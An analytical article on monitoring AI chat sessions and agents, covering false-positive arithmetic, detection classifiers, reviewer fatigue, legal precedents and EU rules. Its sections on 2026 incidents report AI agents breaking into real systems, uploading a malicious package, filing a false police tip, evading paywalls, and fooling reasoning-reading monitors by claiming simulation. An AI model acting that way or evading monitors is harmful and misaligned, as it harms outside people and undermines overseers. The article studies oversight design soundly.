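When harm is rare, most of the people a monitor flags have done nothing wrong, even if the monitor seldom makes mistakes. A company can spare many of them by adding a second check or using a narrow trigger, but it then misses more of the harm. Few published figures show how often monitors make either error, and the best of them concern images of child abuse rather than conversations.

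### Why most flags are wrong

Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are in fact harmful. It depends on three numbers:

- the base rate, p, which is the share of all sessions that are harmful
- the detection rate, d, which is the share of harmful sessions that the check flags
- the false positive rate, f, which is the share of harmless sessions that the check wrongly flags

Harmful sessions that the check flags make up pd of all sessions, and harmless sessions that it flags make up (1 − p)f. Therefore:

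> precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless sessions that a scanner flags, not the chance that a flagged user is innocent. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so even if f is 1 per cent, far more than 1 in 100 flagged users may be innocent.

In an invented example, a company handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful, so p is 1 in 100,000. Its scanner detects 95 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision is roughly 0.1 per cent.

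Catching more of the harmful sessions would barely change this. If the scanner found all 100, precision would still be about 0.1 per cent. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, close to the base rate.

Checking in stages takes fewer resources. Suppose a second, slower model examines only the flagged sessions, recognises 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scanner's, human reviewers receive about 86 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 8 per cent, still below the 21 per cent of referred cars at San Clemente that carried someone deportable.

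The table compares this with two designs that don't scan everything for harm. The trigger-only figures are invented too.

| Design | Harmful sessions sent to reviewers | Harmless sessions sent to reviewers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan alone | 95 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Scan, then a second check | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Trigger only | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Random reading of 1,085 sessions | 0.01 | 1,085 | 0.001% |

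Reading sessions at random is a very poor way to find rare harm. At this rate, reviewers would find one harmful session about every three months, while roughly 9,000 other harmful sessions took place.

The two-stage scan finds four times as much harm as the trigger while exposing the same number of harmless sessions to a reader, but this result depends on the invented inputs. A very specific trigger, like the builders' merchant's rule about unknown payees, might send reviewers 20 harmful sessions and only 100 harmless ones. Its precision would be 17 per cent, about twice that of the scan. The scan would still find 66 more harmful sessions, so the company would have to decide how many extra harmless sessions it is willing to read to find them.

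Counting sessions also understates how well triggers catch people who try repeatedly. If a trigger has a 20 per cent chance of firing in any one harmful session, someone who holds five such sessions has a 67 per cent chance of setting it off at least once. This assumes that the sessions are independent, but a person who has found wording that avoids the trigger will probably keep using it. For an attack that needs only one session, the chance that the trigger fires remains 20 per cent.

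Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognised 90 per cent of the harmful sessions from the two-stage scan and misjudged 2 per cent of the harmless ones, the company would act on 77 harmful sessions and 20 harmless ones a day. About four in five of those actions would be right, which is acceptable for pausing an account. If the company instead reported all these sessions to the police, it would wrongly report about 7,300 a year. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than in this example, so it must be referring only a small part of what it flags or finding much less harm than the example assumes.

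### One user's risk over a year

In the two-stage example, a harmless session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a human reader. Someone who uses the service once a day takes that chance 365 times a year. The probability that a reviewer wrongly reads at least one of those sessions is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^365 ≈ 3.6 per cent

Over ten years it is about 31 per cent. A user who runs ten sessions a day reaches the same figure in one year.

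The first scan flags far more people. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent per session, it would wrongly flag 97 per cent of daily users at least once a year. These errors matter if an automated flag alone has consequences, as it does at Anthropic, which can keep flagged text for up to two years. A company with this hypothetical scanner and the same retention rule would soon have a wrongly flagged conversation on file from nearly every regular user. Anthropic's real error rate may be much lower, but users cannot check it.

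A company can reduce this risk by deleting flags that the second check rejects. In the example, that would clear 99 per cent of the harmless sessions from the file before any person saw them.

### People whom scanners misread repeatedly

A scanner's mistakes don't fall on users at random, because whatever causes a mistake about one person applies again each time that person logs in. The 3.6 per cent figure is based on the assumption that mistakes are spread randomly across users.

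A novelist writing about a school shooting may discuss weapons and motives with a chatbot for months. A palliative-care doctor asks about lethal doses of morphine in order to avoid them. Security researchers test defences by writing the same malicious code that criminals write. Their words resemble those of a dangerous user, and the text may not reveal the purpose that makes them harmless.

Suppose the company has 10 million users with one session each per day, and all 1,000 daily mistakes fall on 1 per cent of them. The average error rate is unchanged, but each person in that group now has a 1 in 100 chance that a reviewer will read any given session. Over a year, 97 per cent of the group will have at least one session read, and the average member will have between three and four read. The mistakes affect fewer people than if they were random, but those people can reasonably feel that the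 company is watching them.

An annual average would hide differences between groups of users. If a company reported only that its reviewers wrongly read one session in 10,000, crime writers could not tell that their own rate was a hundred times higher.

The second check is also weaker if both models tend to make the same mistakes. The figure of 1,000 harmless sessions holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. But if both models learned from similar examples, the second will often flag the same chapter as the first. If the second model wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of the harmless sessions it received rather than 1 per cent, reviewers would get 10,000 of them a day and precision would fall below 1 per cent. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, instead of asking another model the same question about the same passage.

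Reviewers could also record why they cleared a session, so that the novelist's next chapter isn't reviewed from scratch. Exempting the whole account would be risky, since someone planning an attack could first spend a week pretending to write a novel. A better rule would exempt the cleared story but still allow a review if the user began asking about a real school.

### OpenAI's image classifier

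On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier, developed with help from NCMEC, that looks for new images of child abuse, which hash-matching can't find. In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

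Those two improvements are the same result measured in two ways. If a tool finds the same abuse with 52 flags instead of 100, each flag is 1.9 times as likely to be right. The gain is still valuable, because reviewers avoid opening nearly half of the images they would otherwise have seen, and the tool misses almost no additional abuse. But a doubling could mean that the share of correct flags rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent or from 40 per cent to 80 per cent, and these would be very different for the people whose family photographs a stranger looks at. The images came from ChatGPT, and AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that other services may get different results.

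Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each measured something different:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision, for the strongest flags only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Roughly precision, judged by the company's own decision to ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier found 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Detection rate, for one type of image |

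The gap between 72 per cent and 25 per cent doesn't show that the classifier worked better at fal, because fal counted only the classifier's highest-confidence flags and the two services may have had very different amounts of abuse.

The formula shows how much the second point can matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 images on one service is abusive and that a classifier detects 80 per cent of those with a precision of 72 per cent. It then wrongly flags about 3 in 10,000 harmless images. On a family photo service where only 1 in 100,000 images is abusive, the same classifier would have a precision of 2.5 per cent. A company that adopts somebody else's classifier therefore has to measure its precision again on its own users.

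OpenAI also published a model card, a document that explains how a model was trained and how well it works. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights one result in it. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. The share of images it missed was therefore about two and a half to four times as large for Black people as for the other groups. If the test images resemble those the scan checks in use, it protects Black children less than other children.

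An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap, just as an average error rate hides the novelist's problem. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly argue that OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the gap and should now investigate its causes. They also expect similar gaps in rival classifiers, whose makers publish no model cards.

### When the image is illegal but the user is innocent

In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used innocent people's social media accounts to post abuse material. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* cites Markus Hartmann, the head of the state's central cybercrime unit, for the figure. The scanners had correctly identified the material, so every one of these flags would have counted as a success in a test of image recognition.

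A company that reports users to the police needs to measure what share of the people it reports were responsible for the flagged activity. It could report an innocent account holder because of a stolen password, a shared family laptop, or an agent that followed a hidden instruction on a web page. A reviewer can check for a new device or a sudden change of language before concluding that the account holder wrote the prompt.

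Each mistaken referral takes up a prosecutor's time. Thirteen prosecutors handle these cases in the German unit, and in 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations, or about 1,100 each.

Internet Policy Review also reports internal research by the unit on classifiers that search material the police have already seized. The classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7 per cent of harmless files, because the researchers had set them to miss as little as possible. That setting makes sense for one suspect's hard drive, where the base rate is high and officers already have grounds to look. If a classifier with the same error rate examined the 10 million sessions in the invented example, it would wrongly flag at least 500,000 a day. A trigger raises the base rate in the group that the classifier examines, so the choice of whom to scan partly determines precision.

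The article also argues that nobody can establish in advance how accurate a classifier will be on new kinds of abuse material, because there is no complete set of correctly labelled examples to test it against. This is partly right. A company can measure precision after the fact by having experts review the flagged images, as fal did, and it can test the classifier on past cases held out of the training data. But neither method measures how much the classifier misses when offenders change their behaviour to avoid it. The argument applies even more strongly to threats of violence, because reviewers may disagree about whether a flagged conversation was a threat.

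### Alerts that wait for a history

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring several warning signs before it acts, but a test of ChatGPT's parental alerts suggests that it can then miss serious cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts with linked parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

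OpenAI may have good reasons for such a design. Many teenagers write something bleak once, for a school essay or after a bad day, and a parent who receives three mistaken alerts may ignore the fourth. A teenager who expects an alert after every dark remark may also stop confiding in anything connected to a parent. In the formula, waiting for a history raises the base rate among the accounts that can produce an alert. But it cannot catch a crisis that a teenager first mentions on the day it becomes dangerous.

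The test is small. If the testers tried 13 accounts and got no alerts, the true chance of an alert could still be as high as about one in five. The institute measured missed alerts but not false ones, so its result can't show whether OpenAI has struck a bad balance between the two. The institute also receives some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

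Even so, missing all of more than a dozen explicit statements is a poor result for a feature that parents may rely on. One rule could fix much of this problem. If a teenager states an intention to die and mentions a method or a time, the system could send the conversation to a reviewer at once, whatever the account's history. It could still wait for a pattern when the signs are vaguer.

### Reviewers who get tired

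The calculations so far assume that the human reviewer is as careful with the thousandth session of the day as with the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as reviews add up. Fixed rules and a language model gave risk scores to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder or releasing new software. Every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer for approval. The reviewer made no mistakes at first, but after a set number of reviews it became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, until it caught only one dangerous action in five.

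| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds of them, because reviewing harmless actions left less attention for the dangerous ones.

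No human took part, and as Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The shares in the table are also a bad guide to how much a real company should escalate. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by the study's labels, because the cases were deliberately chosen to be hard. In ordinary use hardly any actions are dangerous, so a reviewer who received two thirds of all actions would spend nearly all day approving harmless ones.

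In this model, harmless actions do damage when they reach the reviewer before a dangerous one. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end of the queue could never make the outcome worse. A company that reads stored logs can sort them by risk and largely avoid the problem. Live approval needs a much more selective trigger, because an agent's requests arrive in whatever order its work produces them.

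False positives also take up reviewers' limited attention. If a reviewer can carefully read 50 sessions a day, the two-stage scan in the invented example needs 22 reviewers, and the scan alone needs about 2,000. A company with only ten reviewers could read 500 sessions a day. If they chose at random from the two-stage scan's flags, they would find about 39 harmful sessions, fewer than half of the harmful sessions it flagged. With the trigger-only design, they would find about ten.

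Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but the result is a reason to be cautious about every precision figure. A company can double its reported precision without improving its scanner if its reviewers start to count more borderline sessions as harmful.

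### What companies haven't published

Few developers publish performance figures as OpenAI does in its model card, even for tools that find child abuse images. An engineer who wants to buy a classifier for this purpose usually can't find out how well it performs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety*. Internet Policy Review points out that even for hash-matching, a widely quoted industry figure of one false positive in a trillion has no published method behind it.

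No AI company appears to have published a detection rate, a false positive rate or a precision figure for scans that look for planned violence in conversations. Counts of reports, such as OpenAI's referral total, can't replace these figures.

Precision is the easiest of the missing figures to produce. Reviewers already decide whether each flag was right, so a company only has to count their decisions and publish the total for each category of harm. It should also break the figures down by language and, where it can without collecting sensitive data, by the kind of work people were doing.

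The detection rate is much harder to measure, because it requires knowing what the scanner missed. Reading a random sample of the sessions it passed works for common mistakes but not for rare harm. In the invented example, the scanner passes about 14 harmful sessions a day along with almost 10 million harmless ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 passed sessions a day would find a harmful one about once every two years.

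Small samples are unreliable even when harm is much more common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a natural sample of 100 items with two defects, where one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Evaluators can instead include far more borderline and defective items than a natural sample would, then adjust the results for their true frequency.

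A monitoring company could estimate how much harm its scanner misses by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold for a flag. It could also have staff act out harmful conversations on test accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, and count how many the scanner finds. Using test accounts avoids reading real users' messages, but it tests only for the kinds of harm that the testers think to imitate.

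## Is constant scanning easier to justify for agents than for people?

Constant scanning is easier to justify for an agent's actions than for a person's, because an agent has no legal right to privacy and can do permanent damage before anyone notices. But the messages in an agent's log come from its user and from outsiders, who do have that right, so a company that scans everything its agents read and write is also scanning those people's messages.

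### The case for scanning agents all the time

The Fourth Amendment protects people, and software has no comparable right. Many objections to suspicionless searches, such as the fright of a roadside stop or the indignity of a urine test, have no obvious counterpart for an agent.

Agents also act quickly, and some of their actions are irreversible. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company in a simulated exercise. It instead attacked a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

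An agent may give no sign that it is about to do harm. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, so a reader who believed its explanations might not have been alarmed.

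Requiring individualised suspicion also makes less sense for agents than for people. Thousands of sessions may run on the same model, so a fault that appears in one can appear in the rest, whereas one drunk driver is no reason to suspect the next driver. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same company. A single bad run is therefore a good reason to check other sessions in which the model has similar tools.

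The case for constantly scanning an agent depends on what the agent can do. It is much weaker for an agent that can only summarise documents, because such an agent can't delete a company's records.

### Junkyards and hotel registers

American law already allows surprise inspections of some risky businesses. In 1982, five police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, under a New York law on businesses that take cars apart. They asked for his licence and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that the law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers then checked identification numbers around the yard and found stolen vehicles. The court record didn't explain why they had picked his yard that day.

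In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the inspection by six votes to three. It reasoned that the owner of a closely regulated business can expect less privacy there, and it set three conditions for inspecting one without a warrant:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- The rules would not work without such inspections.
- The law warns owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what officers may inspect.

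Justice Brennan objected in dissent that New York imposed few real rules on junkyards, and that if they counted as closely regulated, almost any business could. The Court moved towards his view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being penalised. It added that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard.

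AI agents don't fit on that list because they work in almost every trade. A builders' merchant doesn't become like an arms dealer by using an agent to pay its bills. If using an agent were enough to bring a business under the exception, the exception would soon cover most of the economy. The Court refused to let it expand that way when it considered hotels.

A firm that checks its own agent hardly needs this exception, because it is more like Burger walking around his own yard than like the police inspecting it. But the agent's log, like a hotel register, is full of information about other people. The Los Angeles case was decided on the hotel owners' rights, and the guests named in the register were not parties to it.

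### Parolees and train crews

Parolees can expect even less privacy than junkyard owners. In 2002, a police officer in San Bruno, California, saw Donald Samson in the street and knew he was on parole. The officer thought there might be an arrest warrant for Samson, but the dispatcher confirmed there was none. The officer searched him anyway, purely because of the parole, and found methamphetamine in a cigarette box.

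The Supreme Court upheld the search in *Samson v. California* (2006), again by six votes to three. Justice Thomas described parole as a way of serving a sentence outside prison. Samson had agreed in writing to searches at any time, with or without cause, and the state had a strong interest in supervising parolees because so many reoffended.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, called the decision an "unprecedented curtailment of liberty". Earlier cases had allowed searches without suspicion only where officials had a special need and a programme limited whom they could search. The officer in San Bruno had neither. California did forbid arbitrary or harassing searches, but Stevens thought the ban gave little protection if an officer never had to give a reason. The search lacked both cause and generality, in Friedman and Stein's terms.

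An agent is like a parolee in that whoever released it sets the conditions it works under, which can include a search at any time. But a parolee has lost some privacy because a court convicted him of a crime, whereas an agent never had any privacy to lose. The agent's user, who hasn't been convicted of anything, is more like someone who shares a flat with a parolee and whose belongings the police see when they search the flat.

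Stevens's objection has little force for the agent itself, because searching software on a whim doesn't harass it. It does apply when a manager audits an agent every week as an excuse to read one employee's requests. A firm can prevent this by applying the same scan to every agent with the same permissions.

The best of the three comparisons is with crews in safety-sensitive jobs, who are checked because of what they are in a position to do. An agent that can move money or change a hospital's software resembles the railway crews in *Skinner*, whose impairment was rarely visible and whose mistakes could kill many people.

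The comparison with railway testing fails because those tests looked for alcohol and drugs, while no single sign shows that an agent is unsafe. The scanner has to interpret whatever the agent did, which can include any message it handled. Train drivers also chose their job and could read the rules, but a supplier who emails an invoice hasn't agreed to have it scanned.

### How Anthropic found its 2026 incidents

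The best public evidence on how companies detect misconduct by agents comes from Anthropic, and all the incidents it covers happened in tests or in the company's internal use, not in customers' deployments.

| Incident | When it happened | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during cybersecurity tests | By July 2026 | By searching 141,006 stored test runs |
| A fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | In August, by scanning transcripts that the first search had missed |
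| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | On 28 September, in its test logs |

Live scanning caught none of the incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began the first search after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, so the trigger was another company's accident. Anthropic tried to cover every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed some. It noticed the missed runs while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside group investigating the incidents, and found the fourth case among them.

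Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live check would have had time to work. Even an hourly scan would have checked the shortest run about ten times.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs (about one in 69 million), and no others as serious.

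The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. The usual safeguards against hacking were off.

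The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the institute's count may include less serious actions. Still, the gap suggests that the danger is concentrated in sessions where an agent has powerful tools and a task that encourages it to attack something, so those are the sessions to scan first.

The Philadelphia case shows how long a problem can remain unnoticed in a stored log. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

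Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, going by the date in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the delay did little practical harm. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person during those 72 days.

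Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the tip, also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and others that worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and that the department processed none of them.

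These incidents are a strong argument for scanning test runs live, but a weaker one for scanning customers' sessions. Most test transcripts contain no customer secrets, so Anthropic could search 481 million of them with little intrusion on anyone's privacy. Isolation was another possible remedy, since Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. By the time it published the October report, it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

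Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors, which block actions, caught them reliably. This is encouraging, but a company that has studied an incident should be able to build a monitor that catches it, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also monitors its agents in layers, so one check can catch what another misses.

### An agent's log is full of other people

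Suppose a customer writes to the builders' merchant that she can't pay for her roof tiles this month because her husband has died. The merchant's agent reads the message, looks up her account and drafts a reply. The log records her bereavement and her debt, along with an employee's instructions on how to treat people who pay late. Even a scan that looks only for misconduct by the agent has to read all of this.

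The employee can at least find out that the firm monitors the agent. The customer thinks she has written to a shop, and she can opt out only by buying her tiles elsewhere.

An agent's log can also reveal more about its user than a chat can. People choose what to type into a chatbot, but an agent with access to an inbox and a calendar may open whatever it needs for the task, including things the user has forgotten. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the EU's AI Act for handling this problem poorly, because agents carry personal information between private and professional settings.

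An agent has no right to privacy, but that does little to justify scanning it constantly. The people whose information it handles still have that right, just as they would if their letters were in a filing cabinet.

Even test logs may contain real people's information. When Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data, some of it may have ended up in the transcript that Anthropic's staff later had to examine.

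### Could a company scan only actions?

One answer is to scan the agent's actions but not its conversations. The software would check which tools the agent used, which addresses it contacted, what it changed, and whether it had permission. The merchant's payee rule already works this way.

Such a scan might have caught most of the 2026 incidents. If an agent is supposed to have no internet access, a connection to a public address is a warning sign, whatever the agent says about it. A rule against submitting forms to outside websites would have stopped the false tip without anyone needing to read about the murder.

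Reading more can make a monitor worse. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other break-ins but missed the one by Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A simple check on where the package went could not have been misled this way, because it would not have used that reasoning.

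Permissions can also prevent an action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum through controls outside the language model. If ordinary software blocks every payment above £5,000, the agent can't exceed that limit, however good its reasons sound.

But scanning only an agent's actions misses harm that depends on what people said. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked for them. At *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Setting prices was part of the agent's job, so a permissions check would not have flagged any of the discounts. A cap on discounts would limit the losses, but the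 firm would have to read the conversations to learn that customers were manipulating the agent.

An email is both an action and a message. A scanner that checks only the recipient will miss a customer list pasted into an email to an approved supplier. If it reads the text to catch the list, it is scanning conversation again.

A list of an agent's actions still contains private information. A payment to a fertility clinic or a meeting with a divorce lawyer reveals a lot about someone, as does a single visit to a psychiatrist, Kagan's example in *Chatrie*. Scanning only actions reduces the intrusion, and a company can reduce it further by having the software report only the rules the agent broke.

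### Could the results count only against the agent?

Alternatively, a company could scan everything but promise to act only against the agent. It could stop the task, withdraw a permission or retrain the model, but it would not use the findings to discipline, ban or report the user. The customs drug-testing programme similarly protected employees from prosecution.

This would remove much of what people fear from a scan. It could also improve safety, because employees might report an agent's strange behaviour sooner if they knew the firm wouldn't use the log against them.

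But a company often can't tell whether the agent or the user is to blame without reading the user's instructions. Suppose the merchant's agent emails the customer list to a stranger. The agent may have followed a hidden instruction in an incoming message, or it may have misunderstood a request. Or an employee who is about to join a competitor may have told it to send the list. In that case, the merchant would have promised to correct an agent that did as it was told and to ignore the employee, who could still copy the list some other way.

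The promise would be even harder for a provider to keep. If a scan for agent misconduct found a user planning a murder, few people would want the company to pause the agent and tell no one. The promise therefore needs an exception for credible threats to someone's life, which the company should disclose to users from the start. Without a clear limit, the exception could grow until the promise meant little.

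Privacy also depends on who sees something, not only on how they use it. The widow in the example may not want a stranger to read about her husband's death, even if they are interested only in the agent. A rule on how the merchant uses the results wouldn't stop the stranger from reading about it.

The merchant could combine the two ideas by scanning actions constantly and reading a conversation only when an action breaks a rule. This approach would still miss some manipulation of the agent, but the widow's message would normally stay unread. It suits agents better than chatbots because an agent's most serious harms usually require actions that a log can record.

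### Does an agent behave better when it knows about the scan?

Supporters of the customs drug tests argued that they deterred drug use. Employees who know about a test have a reason to avoid drugs, because they could lose a promotion or a job if they fail. An agent has no career to protect, so telling it about a monitor won't necessarily affect it in the same way, though training may have taught it to avoid certain behaviour.

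Models that suspect they are being tested complicate this further. A person with that suspicion would usually take more care, but in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, it may have led models to take less. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right about the simulation, so the results don't show how they would behave if they were sure the system was real.

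Being observed may also change what a model admits. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This evidence comes from one investigation of one model, whose answers were inconsistent, but it raises the possibility that announcing a scan makes an agent's explanations less candid without making its actions safer.

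A company shouldn't count deterrence of agents as a benefit of scanning unless it has measured the effect. Justice Kennedy's argument in *Von Raab*, that finding little may be a sign of success, is even weaker for agents. If a scan finds nothing, the agents may be behaving well, or the scanner may have wrongly accepted their explanations. Announcing the scan is still worthwhile because it may deter users from misusing agents and lets honest users decide what to share with them.

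### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require constant record-keeping for some agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains. An agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

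The agent's job therefore matters more than how autonomous it is. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that processes invoices isn't, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The merchant's agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it only paid bills, but it could come under them if it began to judge which self-employed builders were creditworthy enough to buy on account.

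Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have different duties:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | Suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if the system may pose a serious risk |
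| Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them | Tell workers before using the system in the workplace |

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Companies that deploy such agents in Europe have until then to decide what their logs should contain.

The 15-day limit is weak because it runs only from when the company learns of an incident. The false tip in Philadelphia probably wouldn't count as a serious incident under the Act, but its timeline shows the problem. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, which would have met the limit, and the 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted. The separate duty to collect and analyse performance data partly makes up for this, since a provider can't meet that duty if it leaves its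 logs unread.

The Act doesn't require most high-risk systems to keep a full transcript. It mainly sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and helping deployers monitor the system, so a company could argue that a log of the agent's actions is enough. Technical standards on logging and oversight may settle the question, but they were still drafts in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues also noted that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

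Providers are advised to begin with a complete inventory of what the agent does in the outside world, which systems it connects to, where its data goes and whom it affects. A company needs the same inventory before it switches on a scanner, so that it knows whose messages the scanner would read.

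## How can each design be abused, and which limits work?

Scanning everything creates a store of messages that can be misused, and it may discourage people from writing freely. Monitoring only after a trigger is open to pretexts, bias and false reports. The FBI's misuse of stored messages is the best documented. Its improper searches fell sharply after staff had to give a written reason and get approval before searching, but auditors could not check searches that the FBI had failed to record.

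### The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures every year. Agencies may not target Americans, but they also collect the messages Americans send to targeted foreigners. FBI staff can then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

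Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the person running it must have specific facts showing that it is. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of improper searches from about 2016. Some staff were vetting long lists of people under a single justification. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

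The problem continued. The improper searches that the department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for:

- people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020
- people suspected of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- members of Congress

Some staff didn't know they were searching this data, because the software included it unless they opted out. The FBI reversed that default in 2021. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval to search 100 or more names at once, and in 2023 it extended this rule to batch searches of any size.

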